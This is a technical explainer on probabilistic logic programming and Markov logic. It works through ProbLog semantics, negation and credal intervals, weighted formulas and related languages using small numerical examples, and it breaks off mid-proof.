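# Probabilistic logic programming and statistical relational AI: guarantees for learning, and how far people can inspect the models

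## What probabilistic logic programs and relational models are, and what they promise

Statistical relational AI combines first-order logic, probability and machine learning to reason about objects and the relations between them. First-order logic is the standard formal language for general statements about things, such as "every parent of a parent is a grandparent". Probability is needed because most useful generalisations have exceptions and many relevant facts are unknown. In *Statistical Relational AI*, Kersting, Natarajan and Poole (2011) describe the aim as closing the gap between logical and statistical AI, and say that work on it had by then gone on for 25 years.

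Probabilistic logic programming, one part of this field, uses programs made of logical rules and facts, where each fact is true with a stated probability. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, credit David Poole with introducing such programs and Taisuke Sato with the first algorithm for learning them. Advocates claim two advantages over deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind current language and image systems: researchers can prove things about the programs, and people can read them.

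### Objects, relations and rules

In a model of an infectious disease outbreak in a small town, the objects are people, such as Ana, Ben and Carla. A relation is anything that can be true or false of one or more objects, such as being infected (one person) or being in contact (two people). A fact applies a relation to named objects, as in "Ana is in contact with Ben", which logicians write as contact(ana, ben).

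Facts are particular. Rules are general, and they get their generality from variables, letters that stand for any object at all. Two rules describe the outbreak:

- X is infected if X had an exposure from outside the town.
- X is infected if some Y is infected, Y is in contact with X, and Y transmits the infection to X.

Infection appears on both sides of the second rule, so the rule can be applied to its own conclusions. If Ana had an outside exposure and transmits to Ben, and Ben transmits to Carla, then all three are infected, although there is no specific rule for chains of three.

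Grounding replaces the variables in a rule with every object they can stand for. With three people, the outside-exposure rule becomes three statements and the transmission rule becomes six, one for each ordered pair of different people. With a thousand people, the two lines the modeller wrote become 1,000 and 999,000 statements.

Now suppose the model includes only Ana and Ben, who are known to be in contact, and four things are unknown: whether Ana had an outside exposure, whether Ben had one, whether Ana would transmit to Ben, and whether Ben would transmit to Ana. Each can be true or false, which gives sixteen combinations. For each combination, the rules determine who is infected. The result is a possible world, a complete assignment of true or false to every statement in the model.

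A query is a statement whose probability someone wants to know, such as "Ben is infected." That statement is true in ten of the sixteen worlds: eight in which Ben had an exposure himself, and two in which he had none but Ana did and transmits to him. The probability of the query is the total probability of those ten worlds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, defines the probability of every logical sentence this way in *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015). The outbreak rules don't specify how probable each of the sixteen worlds is.

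### Why a table of features is a bad fit

Most statistical methods take a table with one row per case and one column per feature, and treat the rows as independent. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, calls such data "flat" and objects that people use flat models in a world full of relations. In the outbreak, Ben's row can hold his age and symptoms, but it has no natural place for his contacts. Columns for "first contact" and "second contact" impose an arbitrary order, and people differ in how many contacts they have. A column that counts infected contacts omits who they are, and often nobody can fill it in, because the model also has to predict whether those contacts are infected. The rows aren't independent either, since Ben's unknown status affects what we should predict for Carla, and vice versa.

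A table with the columns "ana_infected" and "ben_infected" also loses the fact that both describe the same property of two people. A learning algorithm treats them as two unrelated names. David Poole and Alan Mackworth make this point about switches in an electrical circuit in section *15.1 Exploiting Relational Structure* of their online textbook at artint.info. They add that a modeller may have to build the model before knowing which objects exist.

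One could drop the table and treat every possible fact as a separate random variable. artint.info's *17.1 From Relations to Features and Random Variables* shows that a true-or-false relation among k objects, drawn from a population of n, gives n^k random variables. If each may depend on all the others in any way, a full description takes 2^(n^k) − 1 probabilities. For contact among ten people, that means 100 variables and roughly 10^30 probabilities.

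A single rule for all people avoids this because every grounding of the rule shares the same parameters. In artint.info's *17.3 Learning Interdependence of Relations*, Poole and Mackworth model a shooting in a population of 1,000, where guilt depends on motive, opportunity and possession of a gun. The grounded model has 3,002,000 random variables but only 13 parameters. Russell gives chess as a similar example, since its rules take about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in a language without variables.

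This compactness depends on assuming that the same numbers hold for everyone. Two housemates and two strangers in a shop get the same chance of transmission until someone writes a rule that distinguishes them. Convolutional networks (the usual networks for images) and graph neural networks (which compute over linked data) also reuse one set of parameters in many places, as Poole and Mackworth point out. They claim that relational probability models differ in modularity, because these models work the same way whether an intermediate relation is observed or inferred, while a graph neural network treats the relations in its input differently from those it infers. Compactness is therefore a strong argument for logical models over flat tables, but a much weaker one over neural networks in general.

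### Two families of model, and the difference between numbers and rules

The field has two main ways of putting probability into such rules. A probabilistic logic program, of which ProbLog is the standard example, uses probabilistic facts, which are basic statements that are each true with a given probability, independently of the others. Outside exposures and transmissions would be such facts, and the two outbreak rules would hold without exception. In a Markov logic network, the modeller attaches weights to formulas such as "contacts of infected people are infected", and each violation makes a world less probable but not impossible. The two approaches also differ in what a rule means. In a probabilistic logic program, only what can be derived from the facts and rules is true, so Ana and Ben cannot have infected each other if neither had an exposure from outside. In a Markov logic network,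 the rules are only constraints, so this circular infection is possible because it violates neither outbreak rule.

Models in both families have rules, called the structure, and numbers, called the parameters. An expert can write the rules and fit only the numbers to data, or an algorithm can search for the rules as well. Marra and colleagues explain that fitting only the numbers is easier but makes the model only as good as the user's rules, while searching for rules relies less on the user but is much harder computationally.

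The transmission parameter in the outbreak model has a meaning outside the model. An epidemiologist could compare it with figures from household studies, or could reject the rule it belongs to. A deep network also has parameters, often billions of them, but a single weight only scales a signal on its way from one unit to the next, and an engineer chooses the layers without making any claim about how infection spreads. Advocates have this contrast in mind when they call their models readable, and it is a fair description of small models with well-chosen names. It is less clear whether the contrast holds for a large program with rules that an algorithm found.

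### The promise

Vaishak Belle of the University of Edinburgh traces the case back to John McCarthy, who proposed in the early days of AI to write down what a system should know in a formal language. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle says the main advantage is that outsiders can scrutinise and understand such a representation, and can improve the system's behaviour "by making statements to it". If the outbreak model wrongly lets immune people transmit, someone can fix it by adding one condition to one rule, whereas correcting a neural network would normally require further training. Domingos and Lowd (2019) present Markov logic as a general framework for joining logical and statistical AI and count many deep architectures among its instances.

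Russell has the most ambitious hopes. In 2022 he received a senior fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. In a 2023 interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he describes his subject as "well-founded, interpretable, and provably safe" general-purpose AI. By "well-founded" he means that people can rigorously understand how a system works, what knowledge and goals it has, and what it will do. According to AI2050's project description, *Stuart Russell*, the work combines expressive probabilistic programming languages with a theory of how to design agents from components and with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification.

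Probabilistic programming is related to probabilistic logic programming but different from it. Russell explains the basic idea of probabilistic programming as treating an ordinary program with random steps as a probability model over its possible runs. Such a program need not contain objects and relations, although Russell's own language, BLOG, is built around them.

All this is a research programme, not a result. Russell describes the goal as "to show" that the approach is both powerful and safe, and says what humanity could gain "if successful". The project description calls it an "alternative bet to modern deep learning". Of the five papers listed under it, only one, a 2023 paper on a sampling method, mentions probabilistic programs in its title; another examines a neural network that plays chess. None of the titles mentions a general-purpose system with a proof of safety. In 2015 Russell,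 though enthusiastic, still called inference and learning "the major bottlenecks" in unifying logic and probability.

### Four guarantees that are easy to run together

"Provable" can refer to at least four properties here, and a proof of one is no proof of the others.

A model has one definite meaning if its rules and numbers fix exactly one probability for every possible world. Early attempts to attach probabilities directly to logical sentences often lacked this property. In Belle's example, someone is certain that Alice or Carol smokes and specifies nothing more, and many different probabilities for Alice's smoking fit that statement equally well. A well-formed probabilistic logic program does have one definite meaning, but it relies on assumptions, above all that its probabilistic facts are independent. If everyone with an outside exposure had been on the same bus, a program that treats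 the exposures as independent would still define a probability for every world, but those probabilities would be wrong. For BLOG, no procedure can decide in every case whether a model is well-formed, though Russell notes that some simple sufficient checks exist.

The computed answer may be exact or may come with a bound on its error. An exact method gives the same result as adding up the probabilities of all the worlds where the query is true. Exact computation is intractable in general, as Marra and colleagues point out, so large models often depend on sampling. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the most general sampling method, takes a random walk through the possible worlds and counts how often the query is true. Its results approach the correct probability in the limit if the walk meets certain conditions, but strict rules can keep the walk from meeting them. Even when the conditions hold, convergence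 in the limit puts no bound on the error after a finite amount of computing. For both exact methods and sampling, the "correct" probability is the one the model defines.

Guarantees about learning vary in strength. Some proofs show only that a training procedure settles on some set of numbers. Stronger ones show that those numbers approach the true ones as data accumulate, assuming that the rules are right and that the data come from the process the rules describe. A claim that predictions will hold for new people, or for a bigger town, needs assumptions about how the new cases resemble the old. Russell warns, for example, that weights fitted in a Markov logic network do not generalise to situations with a different number of objects.

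Finally, a system's outputs may be guaranteed to obey a stated constraint. For example, a health authority might require that a system never report an infection without a source. Rules can enforce this constraint if they are part of the computation that produces the answer. Marra and colleagues explain that if engineers use the rules only to penalise a network's mistakes in training, the network learns to satisfy them approximately. Belle reports that some architectures satisfy constraints completely, and considers this necessary when the stakes are high. Even then, the guarantee covers only the constraint as written, and doesn't cover errors in the inputs. A system that misreads a travel record and infers an exposure that never happened can report an infection with a source, which obeys the constraint, and still be wrong. A demand that a system be "provably safe" is a demand for this kind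 of guarantee, with the added difficulty that someone must first define safety formally.

If the infection spread through the water supply, which neither outbreak rule mentions, the model would be wrong about the town. It could still have a definite meaning, exact answers, a training procedure that converges, and outputs that never break the authority's constraint.

A mathematical proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet, but only data can show whether a given town, hospital or database meets them. Benchmarks measure how often a system is right, and how much computation it needs, on particular collections of cases. A good score on one collection carries over to another only so far as the two are alike. Neither proofs nor benchmarks directly measure whether people understand a model, and an accurate program may be as hard to follow as an inaccurate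 one. To learn whether people can use a set of rules to classify new cases or find a mistake, researchers have to give them the rules and measure how they do.

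## How a probabilistic logic program defines one distribution

A probabilistic logic program has one definite meaning because only its probabilistic facts are random. Its rules are ordinary logic, so once we know which of those facts are true, the rules determine whether each other statement is true. Poole published a version of this idea in 1993. Sato gave it a general mathematical form in 1995 and called it the distribution semantics, where "semantics" means a definition of what programs mean. Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010) note in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* that researchers have defined it many times, often for databases and under other names. They built their own language, ProbLog, to search large biological networks. It extends Prolog, the standard logic programming language.

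### From facts to worlds to a probability

Here is the outbreak from the previous section as a ProbLog program for Ana (a) and Ben (b), with invented probabilities:

```
0.1::exposed(a).
0.1::exposed(b).
0.3::transmits(a,b).
0.3::transmits(b,a).

contact(a,b).
contact(b,a).

infected(X) :- exposed(X).
infected(X) :- contact(Y,X), transmits(Y,X), infected(Y).
```

The number before a double colon is the probability of the fact after it. The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables.

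Finding the probability of a query starts with the probabilistic facts, each of which is independently true or false, like the toss of a separate biased coin. The probability of a whole set of outcomes is therefore the product of p for each true fact and 1 − p for each false one, where p is that fact's probability of being true.

The next step is to derive everything that follows from the true facts by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions, and repeating until nothing new appears. Logicians call the result the least model, and any statement outside it is false. Ana and Ben therefore cannot infect each other in a circle, because without an outside exposure the process never derives either infection.

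Finally, add up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which the query came out true. Write F for the set of probabilistic facts, F′ for the ones that are true in a given outcome, R for the rules and ordinary facts, and p(f) for the probability of fact f. The probability of a query q is then

```
P(q) = Σ [ Π p(f) × Π (1 − p(f)) ]
```

where the sum runs over every F′ from which R derives q, the first product over the facts in F′, and the second over the facts in F but not in F′.

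For the query infected(b), the fact transmits(b,a) makes no difference, since Ben can only pass on an infection he already has. That leaves three relevant facts and eight choices:

| exposed(a) | exposed(b) | transmits(a,b) | Probability | infected(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 | true |
| true | true | false | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007 | true |
| true | false | true | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027 | true |
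| true | false | false | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 | false |
| false | true | true | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.027 | true |
| false | true | false | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.063 | true |
| false | false | true | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 | false |
| false | false | false | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567 | false |

The eight probabilities sum to 1, and the five rows in which Ben is infected sum to 0.127.

Adding the probabilities of the proofs, instead of using the table, can give the wrong answer. There are two ways to prove that Ben is infected: he had an exposure (0.1), or Ana had one and transmitted (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). Their sum, 0.13, is too high because it counts the first row of the table twice. The error can be much larger. In an example from Kimmig and colleagues, a network has six uncertain links, and two routes lead from one node to another, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Adding these gives 1.3, which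 can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. The correct answer is 0.94, the total weight of the 40 link combinations, out of 64, that contain at least one of the routes.

Each new fact doubles the number of combinations, so listing them all is feasible for six links but not for sixty. Practical systems instead compile the query into a circuit.

### How independent facts produce dependent events

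Events can be dependent even when the facts they are derived from are independent. In the program above, Ana and Ben each have a 0.127 chance of infection. Under the program's rules, both are infected with probability 0.064, compared with 0.016 if the two infections were independent. Learning that Ana is infected therefore raises the probability that Ben is infected from 0.127 to about 0.50.

The program also supports inferences from a rule's conclusion back to its conditions, without separate rules for them. Learning that Ben is infected raises the probability that Ana had an outside exposure from 0.10 to 0.29, because she may have been the source. If we then learn that Ben had an outside exposure of his own, the probability for Ana drops back to 0.10, because his exposure already explains his infection.

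If two facts really do depend on each other, the modeller has to add their common cause. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's only possible exposure was on the same bus. One can then replace the two exposure facts with

```
0.1::virus_on_bus.
exposed(a) :- virus_on_bus.
exposed(b) :- virus_on_bus.
```

Ana and Ben each still have a 0.1 chance of exposure, but now either both are exposed or neither is. The probability that Ben is infected falls to 0.1, because Ana can no longer infect him unless he has been exposed anyway.

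This trick is quite general. A Bayesian network is a diagram of random variables connected by arrows, without cycles, where each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, recall Poole's result that a program with independent facts can reproduce any such network of true-or-false variables. Each table entry becomes a probabilistic fact, and a rule specifies when that entry applies. Every joint distribution over finitely many true-or-false variables has a Bayesian network, so a program with independent facts can express any of these distributions. The danger is that a modeller leaves out a shared cause, such as the bus.

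Sato's definition does not require the facts to be independent. In *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-statistical Modeling*, Sato and Kameya (2001) allow any joint distribution over the facts and observe that more complex distributions are more flexible but less tractable. ProbLog and most of its relatives assume that the facts are independent.

The label on a fact is also easy to misread, because it can differ from the probability that the fact is true. If someone replaces exposed(b) with 0.1::infected(b), the probability that Ben is infected is still 0.127, not 0.1, because the transmission rule can also make infected(b) true. Sato excluded such programs by requiring that no probabilistic fact match the conclusion of a rule. Cozman and Mauá recommend the stricter rule that no two probabilistic facts match each other either. Under that rule, the label on a fact equals its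 probability.

### Annotated disjunctions, random switches and translation

Many quantities have more than two values, and true-or-false facts are a clumsy way to write them. An annotated disjunction is a rule with several alternative conclusions, each with its own probability:

```
0.6::mild(X); 0.3::severe(X) :- infected(X).
```

An infected person has mild symptoms with probability 0.6, severe ones with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.1. The rule selects one of these outcomes independently for each person.

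De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, explain that one can replace any annotated disjunction with probabilistic facts and ordinary rules that make the choice in sequence. For the symptoms, the replacement is

```
0.6::first(X).
0.75::second(X).
mild(X)   :- infected(X), first(X).
severe(X) :- infected(X), not first(X), second(X).
```

The second number is 0.75 because the program uses that fact only when the first choice fails, which has probability 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Conversely, a probabilistic fact is an annotated disjunction with one conclusion and no conditions.

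PRISM, Sato's own language, uses random switches, each of which takes exactly one of several values on each trial. Sato and Kameya illustrate them with blood types. A switch for each parent picks the gene a, b or o, with probabilities θa, θb and θo, and ordinary rules turn the pair of genes into a blood type. Type A results from the pairs (a, a), (a, o) and (o, a), so its probability is θa² + 2θaθo. The probabilities of these three explanations can simply be added because the explanations exclude one another. PRISM requires every program to have mutually exclusive explanations, and a finite number of them for each observation, to keep computing probabilities and learning them from data efficient. The outbreak program violates the first requirement. To meet it, the modeller would have to restrict the transmission route to cases where Ben had no exposure of his own, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 ×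 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.127. Kimmig and colleagues say this requirement makes it hard to represent in PRISM the network searches for which they designed ProbLog.

The languages differ more in convenience and speed than in meaning. Riguzzi reports in *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming* that programs can be translated between them in time proportional to the program's length. A result proved for ProbLog about which distributions exist therefore also holds for the other languages. The translations preserve the probabilities of queries, but this alone does not show that they preserve what a program implies about interventions.

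When two annotated disjunctions have the same conclusion, they act as independent causes. In an example of Riguzzi's, flu makes Bob sneeze with probability 0.7 and hay fever with probability 0.8. Bob has both, so the probability that he sneezes is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94. The 0.7 on the flu rule is the probability that flu causes sneezing, which can be lower than the probability that someone with flu sneezes. The two are equal only if nothing else can make that person sneeze.

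### Which programs have exactly one distribution

A finite program whose rules never use the word "not" always defines one distribution over worlds, because each choice of facts has one least model and the probabilities of the choices add up to 1. This holds even if the rules contain cycles. For example, Ana's infection can depend on Ben's and Ben's on Ana's. A Bayesian network with one node per statement can't have this mutual dependence, because its arrows can't form a loop.

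Negation needs more care because, in a logic program, "not b" holds when there is no way to derive b. Suppose the outbreak program also had the rule that a person may visit the hospital if they are not infected. Before applying this rule, one has to work out who is infected, which is possible because infection does not depend on hospital visits. A program is stratified if one can always proceed in layers like this. One can check this by drawing an arrow from each grounded condition to the conclusion it supports and marking the arrows that come from a "not". The program is stratified if no cycle contains a marked arrow. Every stratified program has exactly one distribution, as Cozman and Mauá explain. Some theoretical work, such as *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming* (2021), defines a probabilistic logic program as a stratified set of rules over probabilistic facts.

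A broader condition concerns the outcome in each world, regardless of the shape of the rules. A procedure builds a program's well-founded model by repeatedly marking statements true if the rules already establish them and false if the rules can no longer support them. Any statement that gets neither mark stays undefined. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) calls a program uniformly total if no statement is undefined in any world, and presents this as the most general form of the condition under which the distribution semantics is well-defined.

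Programs with infinitely many facts need a different construction. If a program describes an endless series of card draws, each world is an infinite sequence of outcomes and has probability zero, so adding up the probabilities of worlds cannot define the distribution. For each n, Sato and Kameya instead take a joint distribution over the first n facts, and they require that summing out fact n + 1 from the next distribution gives back the previous one. A standard theorem of probability theory then yields a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to sets of worlds and agrees with all of these finite distributions. The least models extend this measure to all other statements. The proof covers every program without negation.

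For infinite programs with negation, the 2011 paper *Well-Definedness and Efficient Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* still imposed a second condition, that a finite number of finite explanations must cover all the ways a query can be true. A later theorem removes this condition; Riguzzi's *Probabilistic Logic Programming* attributes it to his own 2016 work. His example is a game in which a player draws cards until a heart appears, and each draw is a spade, a club or a heart with probability 1/3 each. The query is whether the player ever draws a spade. The first spade could come on the first draw or after any number of clubs, so no finite list of explanations covers the query, yet its probability is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2.

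If the facts are independent with the stated probabilities, and the well-founded model of every world makes every statement either true or false, then every query has exactly one probability, whether the program is finite or countably infinite. This guarantee holds for any probabilities and rules that meet these conditions, even if they are unrealistic.

### Where negation leaves the answer open

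Suppose that Ana stays home if she tests positive, which has probability 0.4. If she doesn't, one of the two stays home to take in a parcel: Ana if Ben does not, and Ben if Ana does not. With f for the positive test, a for "Ana stays home" and b for "Ben stays home", the program is

```
0.4::f.
a :- f.
a :- not f, not b.
b :- not f, not a.
```

If f is true, Ana stays home and Ben does not. If f is false, a depends on b being false and b depends on a being false, so the rules have no layer to evaluate first. Two outcomes then fit the rules equally well, one in which only Ana stays home and one in which only Ben does.

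Logicians call such outcomes stable models. We test a candidate by using it to evaluate every "not" in the rules, then checking that the rules derive exactly that candidate. When f is false and only a is true, "not b" holds and "not a" fails, so the rules derive only a and the candidate passes. The candidate with only b true passes in the same way.

The program doesn't specify how to divide the remaining 0.6 between these two outcomes. P(a) can therefore take any value from 0.4, if all of it goes to Ben, to 1, if all of it goes to Ana.

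Under the credal semantics, the meaning of a program is the whole set of distributions that fit it. Each distribution must give every choice of facts its usual probability, but may divide that probability in any way among the stable models of that choice. Cozman and Mauá took the idea from Thomas Lukasiewicz's work on a related kind of program and named it after the term "credal set", which means a set of probability distributions. The lower bound on a query's probability is the total probability of the choices where the query holds in every stable model. The upper bound is the total probability of the choices where it holds in at least one. For a, the choice with f adds 0.4 to both bounds and the choice without f adds 0.6 to the upper bound alone, so the interval is [0.4, 1]. For b it is [0, 0.6]. For "a or b" both bounds are 1, because somebody stays home in every stable model.

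Cozman and Mauá prove that the lower bounds always behave like the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory, an older theory of evidence. As a result, conditional probabilities have simple bounds as well. The lowest probability of Q given E is

```
L(Q and E) / ( L(Q and E) + U(not Q and E) )
```

where L and U are the lower and upper bounds, as long as the denominator is not zero. If we see that Ana is at home, the probability that she tested positive is at least 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, and the matching formula for the upper bound gives 1.

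Other researchers insist on a single distribution. One way to get it is to use well-founded models with "undefined" as a third truth value, so that a is true with probability 0.4 and undefined with probability 0.6. This gives every program exactly one distribution, but Cozman and Mauá object that probability is already supposed to express uncertainty, and that a 0.6 probability of being undefined is hard to interpret. The approach also can't reason by cases, so it leaves "a or b" undefined when f is false, although one of the two must hold. The language P-log instead uses default assumptions that spread probability evenly where necessary. An even split would give P(a) = 0.7 here, but nothing in the four lines of the program supports it. The intervals seem preferable because they reflect only what the modeller specified.

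If some choice of facts has no stable model, the program has no credal semantics. Cozman and Mauá give a probabilistic version of the barber who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. With probability 0.5 the barber is also a villager, in which case he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't. Because of this contradiction, no query has an answer, not even whether he shaves someone else, so a user has to check a program for consistency before querying it.

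### What the intervals cost

Cozman and Mauá measure how hard inference is by the worst-case complexity of deciding whether the probability of a query exceeds a given threshold. When the probability is an interval, they compare its lower bound with the threshold. They state their results in standard complexity classes. PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities pass an easy test. In PP^NP, the test may also use a solver for the hard search problems of the class NP, and in PP^(NP^NP) it may use an even more powerful solver. PEXP is the version of PP that allows exponential time.

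| Program and semantics | No variables | Variables, with a limit on the arguments of each relation | Variables, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | PP | PP^NP | PEXP |
| General, credal | PP^NP | PP^(NP^NP) | left open |
| General, well-founded | PP | PP^NP | PEXP |

Stratified programs without variables are therefore exactly as hard as Bayesian networks. In the cases the table covers, the credal semantics is one level harder, because each choice of facts requires a search through its stable models. Checking consistency is itself hard, even for programs without variables. These are worst-case results, and a small program like the one about the parcel is easy under any of the three.

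A modeller who wants a single probability instead of an interval can replace the last two rules with the annotated disjunction `0.5::a; 0.5::b :- not f.` This also avoids the extra computation. The program is then stratified and P(a) is exactly 0.7, but the modeller has to justify choosing 0.5.

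## How weighted rules define a distribution in Markov logic

A Markov logic network attaches its numbers to the rules, whereas ProbLog attaches them to the facts. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, illustrate the idea with a small model of friendship and smoking:

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friends of friends are friends | 0.7 |
| People without friends smoke | 2.3 |
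| Smoking causes cancer | 1.5 |
| If two people are friends, either both smoke or neither does | 1.1 in each direction |

They point out that all four formulas are false as statements about everybody, but the formulas still carry useful information about friendships and smoking habits. In logical notation, the third formula is smokes(X) ⇒ cancer(X). It is false only for a smoker without cancer, so it is true of every non-smoker.

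### From weights to probabilities

To get a distribution, one fixes a finite list of objects and grounds every formula. The probability of a world x is then

```
P(x) = exp( Σ w_i × n_i(x) ) / Z
```

where the sum runs over the formulas, w_i is the weight of formula i, n_i(x) is the number of its groundings that are true in x, and exp(s) means e to the power s. Z is the normalising constant, the total of these exponentials over all possible worlds. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

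The normalizing constant Z depends on every weight and every object. With ten people, the friendship model has 120 ground statements, so Z is a sum over 2^120 worlds. A probabilistic logic program needs no such constant, since the products of p and 1 − p already add up to 1.

If two worlds differ only in that one has an extra true grounding of formula i, that world is e^(w_i) times as probable. A world in which three friendless people don't smoke is therefore about 1,000 times less probable than one in which they do, other things being equal. But changing one fact usually affects several groundings. For example, if a friendless person takes up smoking, this can also change whether the cancer formula holds for that person. A weight of zero has no effect, a negative weight makes worlds that break the formula more probable, and an infinite weight makes the formula strict.

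With finite weights, every world has a positive score, so the network always defines exactly one distribution. This requires no condition like stratification, and the formulas may even contradict each other. Richardson and Domingos do assume that different names refer to different objects, that no unnamed objects exist, and that the value of every function is known. They show how to relax each assumption as long as the number of objects stays finite.

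They also prove that Markov logic networks can represent any distribution over finitely many true-or-false variables. The construction uses one formula per world, weighted by the logarithm of that world's probability. Programs with independent facts can also express all of these distributions, so on a fixed finite set of objects the two families differ only in which distributions they express compactly and naturally.

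### One person and one rule

Suppose the model contains one person and only the formula smokes ⇒ cancer, with weight 1.5. Since e^1.5 is about 4.48, the four worlds are

| Smokes | Cancer | Formula | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| true | false | false | 1 | 0.07 |
| false | true | true | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| false | false | true | 4.48 | 0.31 |

and Z is 14.45. The probability of cancer given smoking is 4.48 / 5.48, or about 0.82. The probability of smoking is 5.48 / 14.45, or about 0.38. Without the formula it would be 0.5, so a rule about the consequences of smoking has made smoking itself less likely, though no formula is about smoking alone.

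This happens because the formula is true in three worlds and the person smokes in only one of them. Raising the weight moves probability from the world of the healthy smoker to the other three in equal shares. With an infinite weight, the probability of smoking would be 1/3.

In this network, the weight of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 for cancer given smoking, and of 0.93 for the formula being true, but both conversions generally fail once other formulas mention smoking or cancer. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, remark that finite weights "lack an intuitive interpretation", but they do justify the exponential form. If someone specifies only how probable each formula is, and then picks the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least further information, that distribution has the form of a Markov logic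 network. Here, requiring the formula to be true with probability 0.93 doesn't settle how to divide the 0.93 among the three worlds where it is true, and maximising entropy divides it equally.

The choice of formula matters as much as the weight. If we replace the implication with the conjunction "smokes and has cancer", again with weight 1.5, the probability of cancer is still 0.82 for a smoker and 0.5 for a non-smoker, but the probability of smoking rises from 0.38 to 0.73. Someone who checked only the predictions of cancer given whether a person smokes would find no difference between the two models.

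A modeller can bring the probability of smoking in the first model back to 0.5 by adding the formula "smokes" with a weight of 0.49. But if a colleague later raises the weight of the cancer rule from 1.5 to 3, that probability drops to 0.46, and the modeller has to readjust the weight of "smokes". This is one reason to fit the weights jointly to data.

A ProbLog program with the same distribution makes the mechanism clearer:

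```
0.5::smokes.
0.5::cancer.
0.22::excused.
broken :- smokes, not cancer.
ok :- not broken.
ok :- excused.
```

The number 0.22 is e^(−1.5). The program alone makes smoking and cancer independent, with a probability of 0.5 each. If we condition on "ok" being true, we discard most of the worlds with a healthy smoker, and the probabilities become the 0.38 and 0.82 from before. A weighted formula thus works like evidence about an effect, which changes the probability of its causes.

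The more usual program would state the probability of smoking in one fact, and use a second fact and a rule for the chance that smoking leads to cancer. Changing that chance would then leave the probability of smoking as stated.

### Other meanings for the numbers

Marra and colleagues sort relational models by the kind of graph each model generalises. Directed models resemble Bayesian networks. Undirected models, such as Markov logic, score combinations of values without treating any value as the cause of the others.

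Probabilistic relational models and relational Bayesian networks are directed. A probabilistic relational model gives each column in a database a conditional probability table, which may refer to other columns in the same row or in linked rows. Because a person can have any number of contacts, the model first summarises them, for example by their number or by whether any of them is infected. Relational Bayesian networks instead use formulas that combine probabilities, for example by treating infected contacts as independent causes, like Bob's flu and hay fever in the previous section. The parameters in both kinds of model are probabilities, and changing one does not change the probabilities of the causes. However, the grounded model cannot contain cycles, so two people who can infect each other need separate variables for different times.

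Relational logistic regression is also directed, but its parameters are weights. In *Probabilities of the third type*, Weitkämper (2022) gives the probability of a statement given its parents as sigmoid(Σ w_i × n_i), where n_i counts the true groundings of formula i and sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Each true grounding of formula i therefore adds w_i to the log odds. Suppose infection has a constant term of −3 and a weight of 0.8 per infected contact. The probability of infection is then 0.05 with no infected contacts, 0.10 with one and 0.73 with five, and each contact multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The same weight applies however many contacts there are. With a weight of 1.5 for smoking, the probability of cancer for smokers is 0.82, as in the Markov logic network, but the probability of smoking stays as the modeller set it. Since the counts grow with the population, weights from a small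 town may not suit a large one.

Probabilistic soft logic is undirected like Markov logic, but its statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For example, a rule might say that friends of smokers smoke. If Ana and Ben are certainly friends, "Ana smokes" has degree 0.9 and "Ben smokes" has degree 0.6, then the conclusion falls 0.3 short of the condition. The weight is the penalty per unit of shortfall, so with a weight of 2 this grounding multiplies the probability density by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The advantage of this approach is that finding the most probable assignment becomes a convex optimisation problem, which is tractable even for large models. However, Ben's 0.6 is a degree of truth and does not mean there is a 60% chance that he smokes.

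### Weights on logic-program rules

*Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (Lee and Wang, 2016) joins the two families in a language called LPMLN, which puts weights on the rules of a logic program. If a world is a stable model of the rules that are true in it, its score is the exponential of the sum of those rules' weights; otherwise its score is zero. Dividing each world's score by the total of all scores gives its probability. Rules with infinite weight are strict.

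Rückschloß and Weitkämper compare LPMLN with Markov logic using the example of a doorbell. Anna answers the door if Kilian doesn't, and Kilian answers if Anna doesn't. Each rule has weight ln 2, so each satisfied rule doubles an outcome's score. In Markov logic, the probability that nobody answers is 1/13, and the other three outcomes, including the one in which both answer, have probability 4/13 each. LPMLN excludes the outcome in which both answer, because neither rule then gives a reason for either person to answer. The probability that nobody answers becomes 1/9, and the probabilities that only Anna or only Kilian answers are 4/9 each.

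Lee and Wang prove that LPMLN generalises ProbLog. Their translation makes every ProbLog rule strict and replaces each fact of probability p, if p lies strictly between 0 and 1, with two weighted rules: one with weight ln p that asserts the fact, and one with weight ln(1 − p) that forbids it. The proof runs as follows:

1. In a well-defined ProbLog program, each choice of true facts has a well-founded model with no undefined statements. By an older theorem, this model is also the only stable model for that choice, so each choice leads to exactly one world.
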